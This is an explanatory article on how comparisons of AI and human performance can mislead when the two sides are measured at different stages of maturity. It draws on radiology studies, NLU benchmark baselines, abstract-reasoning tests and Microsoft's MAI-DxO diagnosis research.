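# Mismatched maturity in comparisons of human and AI capability

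## What is a maturity mismatch between humans and AI?

A maturity mismatch is a comparison between AI and humans in which the two sides are at different stages of maturity. Maturity here means how far people have developed, tested and corrected a system or a profession and fitted it to the conditions in which it works. People often compare AI with humans by claiming that a system reads scans better than radiologists, drives more safely than human drivers, or still cannot do what a junior programmer does. Each claim rests on two measurements, one of the AI and one of the humans, and somebody chose when and under what conditions to take each.

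The mismatch can favour either side. A company may compare its system's score on a tidy collection of stored cases with a hospital's error rate on ordinary days, which favours the system. A critic may compare an early version of a system, in its first month in a real clinic, with specialists backed by decades of institutional practice, which favours the people. Even if both measurements are accurate, readers would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the difference between AI and people, because part of it comes from the difference between a laboratory and a workplace.

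Laboratory performance is how well a person or AI system does on selected cases under conditions the experimenters control. Field performance is how well they do on the cases that arise under ordinary working conditions. The lab-to-field drop is laboratory performance minus field performance, and both AI systems and people have one.

### Maturity on each side

People's ability to do a task matures at two levels, the individual and the profession. An individual trains, gets licensed and then practices for years. The profession accumulates instruments, records, colleagues to consult, rules about who may do what, and ways of finding out what went wrong. Together, the individual and the profession are the incumbent, the established way of doing the task.

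A human baseline, the human result that researchers compare an AI's result with, may capture all of this or very little of it. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study, radiologists with up to ten years in their posts had a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 72.2%, against 53.3% for trainees. The confidence intervals are wide, but an AI with a sensitivity of 65% would have beaten the trainees and lost to the radiologists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a baseline that requires no professional standing, drawn from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a question about general human ability better than a question about radiology. Such differences are why *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*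 (2026) objects that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) and on which people happened to take it.

An AI system's stages of maturity are easier to put in order. Developers first train a model on past cases and test it on others they held back. The system then runs on live cases in a silent trial, where the people doing the work cannot see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this stage between model development and clinical evaluation. Next comes supervised use, where people see the output and can overrule it, and finally unsupervised use, where nobody checks each decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence on heart-care AI in much the same way, into studies on historical data, silent deployments,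 and systems that clinicians use and that measurably affect care.

Each stage of testing exposes faults that the previous one cannot. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a test on stored cases from elsewhere shows whether a model works for new patients and institutions. A silent trial also shows whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether the system is too slow or raises too many alerts to be practical. Only a study that shows clinicians the output can reveal whether they act differently and whether patients do better. Passing a stage is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review, led by the university's researchers, found huge variation in how teams run silent trials and no clear guidelines for them.

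Engineers measure the maturity of a technology on a general scale called the technology readiness level. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a seven-level version in 1974, and NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* dates the present nine levels to the 1990s. Level 1 is basic science at the first step towards a practical use. The US Government Accountability Office, in its *Appendix VIII* on the scale, puts laboratory demonstrations at around level 4 and successful operation in the intended environment at level 9. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data. In that version, a system is only as mature as its least mature part, so an excellent model that relies on an untried data feed is an immature system. The scale fits machines better than professions. A newly licensed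 doctor, for example, is a beginner working in a hospital that has long been at the equivalent of level 9.

### The four pairings

Medicine distinguished laboratory results from field results long before anyone needed the distinction for AI. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* gives prevention researcher Brian Flay's 1986 definitions. An efficacy trial tests whether a treatment does more good than harm under optimum conditions, and an effectiveness trial tests this under real-world conditions. *Tempering implementation optimism* reduces the definitions to two questions, "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" A treatment that can work does not necessarily work in practice.

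Confusing efficacy with effectiveness produces double standards, and *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* (Krachler, Norberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one that closely resembles a maturity mismatch. Swedish general practitioners had asked that a programme of health conversations for people aged 40, 50 and 60 meet the same standard of evidence as statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Krachler and colleagues reply that the statin trials show what the drug does in selected, closely monitored patients. In routine care, only about half of patients take their long-term medication as prescribed. The general practitioners were therefore accepting statins on their efficacy while requiring the conversations to prove their effectiveness. Some of Krachler's group have published on the Swedish programmes, so the group is hardly neutral, but its argument does not depend on whether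 the conversations work.

A comparison can use either laboratory or field results for the AI, and either for people, which gives four possible pairings. To see how much this choice matters, suppose an AI system gets 90% of cases right in the laboratory and 78% in the field, while professionals doing the same task get 84% right in the laboratory and 76% in the field.

| AI | People | Gap, AI minus people | Bias as an estimate of the field gap |
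|---|---|---|---|
| Field, 78% | Field, 76% | +2 points | None: matched stage |
| Laboratory, 90% | Laboratory, 84% | +6 points | Depends on whose drop is larger |
| Laboratory, 90% | Field, 76% | +14 points | Flatters the AI |
| Field, 78% | Laboratory, 84% | −6 points | Understates the AI |

The AI is 14 points ahead or 6 points behind, and nothing about the AI or the professionals has changed. A short identity shows where the 14 points come from:

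AI(lab) − human(field) = [AI(field) − human(field)] + [AI(lab) − AI(field)]

The equation holds for any numbers because the right-hand side subtracts AI(field) and adds it back. The first bracket is the matched comparison in the field, here 2 points. The last bracket is the AI's own drop from lab to field, here 12 points, so 12 of the 14 points in the headline don't depend on the professionals' performance. The drop in this example is invented, but such drops do occur. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports an average loss of sensitivity of nearly 8 points for commercial systems.

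The unfavourable pairing works the same way, except that the error comes from the drop in the professionals' performance from lab to field. AI(field) − human(lab) equals the field gap of 2 points minus that 8-point drop, which gives −6.

The two matched pairings also give different results. A matched laboratory comparison is fair for laboratory performance, but it predicts the gap in the field only if both sides' scores drop by the same amount. In the example, the AI loses 12 points and the people lose 8, so the AI's lead shrinks from 6 points to 2. If the AI had lost 8 points and the people 12, its lead would have grown to 10.

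### Why people do worse in the field too

Trained professionals can also show a lab-to-field drop, even though they spend their careers in the field. Some of the best evidence comes from actors posing as patients. Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, trained local people to present a textbook case of suspected tuberculosis, with a persistent cough and a fever, and sent them unannounced to village clinics, township health centres and county hospitals. The doctors had agreed to such visits within the following six months but did not know when they would happen. Across 274 visits they managed 41% of cases correctly, by a lenient standard that counted any referral, chest X-ray or sputum test. Weeks later the researchers gave village and township doctors the same case openly, as a test. Their rate of correct management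 was 45 percentage points higher in the test than in practice, and their rate of prescribing unneeded antibiotics was 24 points lower.

Researchers call this the know-do gap. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes it as a regular finding in most studies of this design, and *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that in Delhi the use of X-rays and sputum tests was 62 points higher on test cases than with the actors. The case was identical in both settings, but the conditions differed in ways that can explain the gap. In the Chinese test, the doctor knew that somebody was recording the answers and had been told that the patient would answer every question and follow every instruction. On a working day, doctors have neither the observer nor that assurance, and they also face queues, fatigue and fees. It would be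 wrong to assume that hospital specialists in rich countries have gaps this large, but there is little reason to think they have none.

The human drop also doesn't always go in the expected direction. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had already read in the clinic. They did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Perhaps the laboratory lacked the stakes and routines that keep clinical readers attentive. A human drop below zero reverses the last row of the table, so an AI measured in the field would look better than it should against those radiologists measured in the laboratory. The direction of bias in an unmatched pairing is therefore a strong presumption that needs to be checked for each task.

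### A finished incumbent against a prototype

A comparison can be mismatched even when both sides are measured in the field. One side may be a prototype, which works but has not yet been tested and corrected in ordinary use, while the other went through that process decades ago. NASA gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cell. A proposed major improvement to it would start at technology readiness level 1, while the existing design stayed at level 9. Comparing the two at that point would show which one to fly, but very little about which was the better idea.

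Kwong and colleagues give a clear medical example. Their model predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On stored data, its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a silent trial from August to December 2020 it scored 0.50, and at its working threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had more obstructions on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. Most of the drop came from the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, and the new set contained PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85 with no new training cases. After retraining on both sets of patients, the model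 scored 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

That second trial is the better evidence, because the team developed its fix using the first trial's cases. The recovery was incomplete in the second trial, where the model correctly cleared 52% to 54% of unobstructed kidneys, compared with 69% on the stored data.

A comparison with urologists in the autumn of 2020 would have found the model useless. That would have been the right answer for a hospital deciding whether to use it that autumn, but badly wrong as a judgement of what AI could do with such images. The opposite mistake is to judge every failing prototype as if it had already been repaired. Kwong and colleagues could vouch for their repaired model only after testing it on new patients.

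### Where mismatches come from

Most mismatches are probably unintentional. Test designers select their cases, sometimes because real data are too sensitive to obtain, and *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) attributes part of AI's shortfall in real use to unrealistic test scenarios. Preparation is often unequal. Developers may spend months tuning a system that is compared with people given one page of instructions, or experienced professionals may be compared with a carelessly prompted model. Such scores misstate what either side can do, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for giving both sides the same instructions, response format and tools. Reports may also leave out human support, as when a clinician catches a system's errors and the system is credited with the joint result. Some tests deny people tools they would normally have. Most of the earlier studies cited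 in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* found fewer false alarms when radiologists could see a patient's previous mammograms, so a test that withholds them puts the radiologists at a disadvantage. Delay between test and publication usually works against the AI. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the newest model named in a medical paper was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023 and eighteen months old by mid-2026. In the median randomised trial it was 21 months old, and the main reason seems to be the choice of model, since 62% of the trials tested a family that its developer had discontinued. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the capability gap across several fields, using an index that combines many benchmarks.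 The median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the index. Most of those test dates are estimates, and the gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested.

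## Does a low score show inability or poor preparation?

A low score may mean that a person or system lacks an ability, or that something about the test kept the ability from showing. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does under the constraints of a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped, while someone who speaks only English cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin because they lack the competence. Laboratory and field performance are both performance in this sense, so even a comparison at a matched stage can mislead about competence if one side had better instructions, more practice or a more suitable way to answer.

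### Species-fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence, although researchers who study infants and animals rely on it. Babies drop their toys as though they don't know that things fall, but psychologists suspected that their hands were just clumsy. They showed babies a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, which revealed that they did expect unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might only reflect the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases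 but never the grammar, which is better evidence of inability than a failure to speak.

Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it allows for such constraints, and draws three ways to do this from work on image classification. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture of a cat that are too small for people to notice can make a neural network classify it as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes that still fooled the networks also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

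Another way to distinguish inability from poor preparation is to give each side material that suits it. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way on patches selected for networks. It had declined only gradually on patches taken from experiments on people, which seemed to show a different kind of vision.

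The third is to give people a machine's limitation, as Zhou and Firestone did in an experiment on images that look like noise but that networks had confidently labelled as everyday objects. One showed segmented vertical bars on a swirling background, and a network labelled it "crossword puzzle". A person would normally describe the bars and swirls, but the network could only choose from the fixed list of labels in its training data. Zhou and Firestone restricted people in the same way, showing them each image with the network's label and one or more others drawn at random from the list, such as "school bus", "bagel" or "starfish". People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Part of the labels' strangeness therefore came from the answer format, which left no way to say that something looked like a crossword but wasn't one. But doing better than chance is weak evidence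 that people and networks see such images alike.

### Unequal help in both directions

Poor preparation can put the AI at a disadvantage. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In "The dogs that the boy feeds bark", for example, "bark" must agree with "dogs" even though "the boy feeds" comes between them. People did better on the hard cases. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) recounts a study by Lampinen (2023), who pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance on the task. When Lampinen gave models prompts containing a few examples, in place of the preparation people had received, the models did as well as the people or better. They also coped with sentences nested more deeply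 than any the people had seen, though there are no human scores at that depth for comparison. The original gap was therefore weak evidence that people have a grammatical ability that language models lack.

Human baselines can suffer from poor preparation too. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores that natural language understanding (NLU) systems were then beating. Their main case was SuperGLUE, a benchmark of ten English-language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them, and four of those six show how differently the benchmark's builders had treated the people. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, RTE asks whether one statement follows from another, and the other two test reading comprehension.

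| Task | Workers' hourly pay | Share of test items people answered | People's score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | $17 | 17% | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ | $23.75 | 3% | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| ReCoRD | $3.60 | 100% | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC | Not stated | 100% | 81.8 | 89.6 |

People trailed the systems by the most on tasks where pay was lowest or unstated. Declerck and colleagues suggest low pay as one cause, but four tasks that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish it. Workers also received little training. On RTE, a two-way choice, they practised on 20 examples and qualified with 65% correct, while the systems were specialised and tuned for the benchmark by their developers. On SQuAD1.1, a separate reading test, the scorers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the truth, so a reasonable difference of opinion counted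 as a human error.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One MultiRC passage reports that an art collector died at 81. The answer key marks "At the age of 81" as true, "81" as false and "80 years old" as true. A careful reader loses points on such an item, while a system may learn a dataset's quirks from its training examples. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants answered six items from another SuperGLUE task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The majority disagreed with the official answer on three. Six items are too few to show how common the problem is, but *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that across nine benchmarks, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average.

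An earlier study by Nangia and Bowman, which Declerck and colleagues cite, tried to measure the effect of unclear items. On GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, restricting the test to items on which five people all agreed shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than 3 points on average. That figure probably overstates the correction, because selecting items on which people agree is bound to raise people's scores. More tellingly, the study also found that on some tasks the systems scored lower on these items than on the full set, which suggests that they had learned the dataset's quirks.

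Some flaws favored people. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score was based on the majority vote of several workers, which cancels out individual mistakes and gives a higher score than a typical worker would get alone. Declerck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the benchmarks did not show whether systems or people were ahead. Medicine has a similar problem with tests that deny doctors the reference works they would normally consult.

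### When failure hides ability, and success hides a shortcut

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. Researchers readily ask whether a language model that succeeds really has the ability or has found a trick, but they seldom ask whether a model that fails has an ability that the test concealed. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows incapacity "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks factors separate from the ability under test.

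A model can score low because the task demands more than the skill being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) tested grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also measured which sentence the models gave the higher probability. The models often did better on the probability measure. Answering the question requires a model to judge sentences explicitly, which is a different skill from tracking grammar.

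Too little computation can also hide ability. Models that write out intermediate steps solve problems that they fail when they have to answer at once, and letting them reason for longer can turn failure into success on the same question. The third factor is interference inside the model. In experiments, small networks trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) could contain a general method for the task and still give wrong answers, because examples they had memorised earlier interfered with it.

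These cases show that hidden competence exists, but not how often it explains a failure. It is also well documented that high scores can overstate ability. Declerck and colleagues report that one language model, BART, correctly answered 76% of a set of factual questions, but less than 2% of questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found both errors at once in more recent models. The study used ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "above and below". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids showing before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then judged whether each rule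 captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended.

OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as tables of numbers and could run Python code, got 75.6% of them right. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73.0%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, gave such a rule for a puzzle whose answer was the colour in the middle of the input. The rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but the numbers were arbitrary codes for colours, so renumbering the colours could break it.

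When the models received images, accuracy alone understated their abstract reasoning, rather than overstating it as in the other format. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules captured the intended idea. The model had often found the intended rule but failed to draw the answer.

The human side of this comparison is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Around 19% of the rules behind people's right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were shortcuts, which is unlikely, the share of shortcuts among people's rules would rise to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also had no chance to exploit the number codes because, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had tested them on the version that used them. The models' wording does support the main finding, since their rules mentioned cells, rows and values far more often than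 people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

Millière and Rathkopf would add that using an unusual method doesn't prove a model lacks an ability. A model that adds numbers by a general procedure unlike the human one can still add. But the method has to keep working on new cases, and a rule that depends on arbitrary colour codes may not.

### Right once and right every time

A system can also have an ability but use it unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

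The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure of peak performance, which credits success within four attempts. They averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, on a strict measure of dependable performance, which requires a model to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. The strict score matters more for an agent working unsupervised through a long chain of steps.

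A lack of computation doesn't fully explain the failures. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. Still, the 86% doesn't estimate how dependable the models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models on a trial panel got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers judged it easy for people. This selection focuses on the weak points of AI systems and leaves out questions that people tend to get wrong.

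Comparing the 86% with an assumed human score of 100% would also be a mistake, because Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that "a majority of humans can complete", which is a much weaker standard than answering every variant correctly every time. To get a human baseline for the strict score, the same people would have to answer all the variants repeatedly, and one wrong answer would fail the whole family. The sessions would have to be well spaced, because people remember questions they have just answered, while a model can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

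People's answers vary on a second attempt. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested people on everyday reasoning questions they had first got wrong, and found only moderate consistency between their two answers. Human baselines often hide this variation. In *CARETS* (2022), a consistency test for systems that answer questions about images, the human answer to each question was the majority vote of five workers. The same people can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable, depending on the scoring rule. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five will be right about 99% of the time, but a single worker will be right four times in a row only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

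### What would show inability?

If poor preparation can excuse any failure, no test could show that a system lacks an ability. A dispute over analogies shows how this excuse can arise. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, and that the models were bad at counting.

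That reply is legitimate because researchers can test it. If counting is the obstacle, a tool that only counts should raise the score. If the score stays low, that explanation is wrong, and anyone who still believes the model has the ability needs to name another obstacle and test that one. But the help must not contain the solution. A prompt that explains how to solve this kind of analogy would raise the score without showing that the model could have found the method itself.

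How much a failure counts against a system depends on how often a capable system would fail under the same conditions. Suppose a system without the ability always fails a test, and a capable one fails it 40% of the time because the instructions are confusing. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system lacks the ability by 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). If clear instructions, suitable tools and enough time cut a capable system's failure rate to 2%, a failure multiplies those odds by 50. Good preparation therefore makes a failure stronger evidence of inability, so people who doubt a system's abilities have as much reason to insist on it as people who believe in them.

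Firestone gives an example of a failure that survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine performed at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. Kim and colleagues ruled out blurred vision as the cause. The answer format could not explain the failure either, since people and networks chose between the same two labels. The task also did not depend on anything uniquely human, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples.

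Even this result applies only to the kind of network that Kim and colleagues tested, which passes information through its layers in one direction. They suggested that such networks would need a fundamentally different design to learn the relation efficiently. Firestone likewise limits the conclusion to "these machine-learning implementations" and says a more accommodating test might one day overturn it.

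## Do AI systems diagnose better than doctors?

On written and simulated cases, the best AI systems now diagnose more accurately than individual general doctors. There is much less evidence on how they compare with ordinary care, in which a doctor can look things up, call a specialist and ask the patient to come back next week. Most of the widely reported studies compare the two at a matched stage, because both work in the laboratory. But laboratory conditions can be very different from those doctors have experience with, while language models are built to handle typed exchanges like the ones used in these tests.

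The most discussed system is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, which leads a language model through a diagnosis step by step. Microsoft's researchers released a preprint on it in 2025 and published a later version of the study in the journal *Science* in October 2026. The doctors' main reported score was 20% in the preprint and 36% in *Science*.

### How the MAI-DxO test works

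*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 304 consecutive cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these cases to teach doctors, and chooses them partly because they are hard. Earlier tests of medical AI usually gave all the facts at once, often with a list of possible answers. In this test, the doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences, such as a report that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs, and can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a single diagnosis.

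A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so a player must order a particular blood test rather than "blood work". Players often asked for tests that the published case didn't mention. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which revealed that they had departed from the original doctors' approach. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

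Another model, the judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, mostly because the judge had been too strict. The evaluation also adds up costs, to discourage players from ordering every scan available. Each visit costs $300, and each test is priced from a large American health system's price list.

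MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. They keep a ranked list of likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, object to needless expense and check the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

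Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain as the human baseline. They had a median of 12 years' experience; seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept hidden while building the system. The doctors got 19.9% right, spending an average of 11.8 minutes and $2,963 on each case, and the best doctor got 41%. At its most accurate setting, which combined the conclusions of several simulated panels, MAI-DxO got 85.5% of all 304 cases right. AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 hidden cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap.

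Higher spending and extra preparation don't explain most of the lead either. The most accurate setting cost $7,184 a case, more than twice what the doctors spent, but a cheaper one reached 79.9% for about $2,400. The developers had 248 cases on which to refine their system and the doctors had none, but o3 scored 78.6% with only a short, plain prompt, so most of the lead came from the underlying model.

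The doctors were at a clear disadvantage, however, under the rules, which barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues reasonably explain that the original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the test might have measured AI on both sides. But the ban also removed tools that doctors use every day. A language model retains much of what it has read, while a doctor who would normally check a textbook has to rely on memory.

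The choice of cases matters at least as much. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure false alarms. Suppose 2 of every 100 patients at a clinic are seriously ill, and a system finds both but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. It would send about ten people for unnecessary tests to find the two who needed them, yet it could still score 100% on a test in which everyone is ill.

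Doctors learn that hoofbeats usually mean horses rather than zebras, meaning that a common illness is more likely than a rare one. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* alludes to this saying when it questions whether the system can recognise horses. General practitioners spend their careers seeing mostly common illnesses, so their habit of expecting them is part of their maturity, but it lowers their scores on a set of cases that editors chose for being unusual. MAI-DxO may have the opposite weakness, expecting rare illnesses in patients who have common ones, but this test could not reveal it.

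### Why the doctors' score rose from 20% to 36%

The version in *Science* removed one of these handicaps by giving doctors reference materials. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, and the doctors 36%. The researchers also added more typical emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Not all of the 16-point rise can be credited to the references. Doctors without references scored 22% in the later study, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on a Korean news site. That is about 2 points above the doctors' score in the preprint and 14 points below the score of doctors who could use textbooks and web searches.

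| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references, hard cases | 19.9% | 22% |
| Doctors with references, hard cases | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, hard cases | 85.5% | 83% |
| Doctors with references, emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |

Even the 14-point gain measures the value of references only if the doctors and cases were alike in the two conditions. Web search also lets doctors find the published case, which is why Nori and colleagues banned it. If that happened in one attempt in ten, it alone could add nearly 8 points to an unaided score of 22%, more than half of the gain. AI summaries in the search results could add more. Both would make the doctors look better than they would with only their own reasoning and ordinary reference works. Still, looking up a similar published case is a legitimate way for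 a doctor to approach a puzzling patient.

An older experiment suggests that a gain of about this size is believable. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave doctors 302 cases from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series and asked them to list up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The right diagnosis appeared on about a third of the lists doctors made unaided, and on 44.4% of those they made with search engines and other standard resources. The scores themselves can't be compared with Microsoft's, because these doctors received each case as a finished summary and could name ten diseases instead of one.

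The AI also changed between the versions. The preprint's 85.5% came from o3 with several panels combined. The best results in 2026 came from two later OpenAI models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a simple prompt, and MAI-DxO added about 4 points, giving the headline 83%. With GPT-5.5, MAI-DxO raised the score from 72% to nearly 87%. The fall in the headline figure from 85.5% to 83% is therefore not evidence that the technology got worse.

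On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the orchestrator, at a similar cost. MAI-DxO's simulated panel seems to help on puzzles and with weaker models, but to add little where a strong model already does well.

The emergency cases are the better guide to medical practice. The system's lead over doctors with references was 33 points on these cases, compared with 47 on the hard cases. That is still a large lead, but 박 describes the patients as emergency admissions, which would exclude the many people whom an emergency department examines and sends home. If so, the test cannot assess decisions about whom to send home, which are a large part of the job.

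### One generalist or a hospital?

Even with references, each doctor in these tests worked alone. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". In their example, a primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would form an initial impression and refer the patient to an oncologist, who would order the advanced tests. The benchmark required the primary care doctor to do the oncologist's part too, so a low score partly reflects how much work the test gave generalists outside their role.

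Which doctors AI should be compared with depends on the decision being made. A patient in a remote area may have access to only one overworked generalist, perhaps with a slow internet connection. For that patient, the comparison in *Science* is about right or even overstates the human alternative. A large hospital deciding whether to let AI handle its difficult cases should compare the system with the specialists who handle them now. The claim that AI diagnoses "better than doctors" covers both situations, but the published numbers support it only for the first.

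These cases can't provide the missing baseline for a hospital team, because each was published with a final diagnosis that a hospital team had already reached. The original doctors and their colleagues would score close to 100% on them. That score would be as misleading as the 20%, because patients whom the same hospitals misdiagnosed without anyone discovering the mistake never became teaching cases. A fair comparison would need new patients, with teams and AI systems committing to an answer before anyone knew the correct diagnosis.

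Microsoft has planned something closer to this with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Сизов, patients will receive normal care, including specialist consultations, and those who consent will also use MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare its recommendations with those of the patients' doctors. This would compare AI with doctors when both are working with real patients, although patients may describe their illness better the second time.

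### Real records and an unfamiliar chat

Researchers at the same hospital had already tested AI on 76 real emergency department cases, as part of the study *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). They gave OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, the text of each patient's record as it stood at three points: when the patient arrived, after the emergency doctor had examined them, and when they were admitted to a ward or intensive care. Two experienced hospital physicians worked from the same text, and other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI.

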